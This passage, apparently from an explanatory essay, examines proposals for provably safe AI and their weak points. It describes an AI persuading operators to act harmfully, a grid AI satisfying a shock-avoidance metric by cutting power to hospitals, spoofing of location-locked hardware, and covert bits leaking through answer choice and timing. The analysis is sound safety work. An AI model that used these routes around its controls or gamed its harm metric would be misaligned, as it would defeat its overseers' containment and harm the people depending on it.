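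Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest AI hardware that uses a satellite positioning module to check its location and works only in permitted places. Such a module is easier to spoof than the delay checks in the previous section.

### No serious harm

An AI that can send messages escapes energy limits because of the trigger problem, and the trigger can be a person. A message that persuades an operator to open a valve takes almost no energy to send, but whatever flows through the valve may release far more.

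A proof that an AI's messages cause no serious harm therefore has to include people in the world model. If the model lets them do anything physically possible, the proof fails, because somebody might do something terrible after reading any message. If the model restricts what they might do, the guarantee depends on a claim about human psychology. Such claims have exceptions, and a persuasive AI might be better than anyone at finding them. Ammann agrees that the framework isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains better.

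Even with a perfect model of people, someone would still have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in normal conditions and fail once a capable system tries to satisfy it. For example, an AI that runs a power grid and is required only to ensure that nobody receives an electric shock could do so by cutting off the power, including to hospitals.

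Ammann describes a way to limit what an AI can communicate without modelling the people who read its output. Users would ask it only for solutions to formal problems, and a verifier would pass a solution only if it came with proofs that it is correct and unique. The AI could then either give that solution or decline, so it could convey at most one bit of its own choosing. If 1,000 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about 10 bits.

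This is the nearest thing to an energy limit for information, and it also needs a boundary premise. If the AI could choose among 1,000 moments to reply, the timing could carry about 10 more bits. The bits also add up over many questions, and Hatfield-Dodds points out that a trivial loop can keep asking a tool what to do next and then do it. The limit also doesn't make the requested answer safe. If someone asks which of a million molecules binds most strongly to a certain receptor, the correct answer may be a poison.
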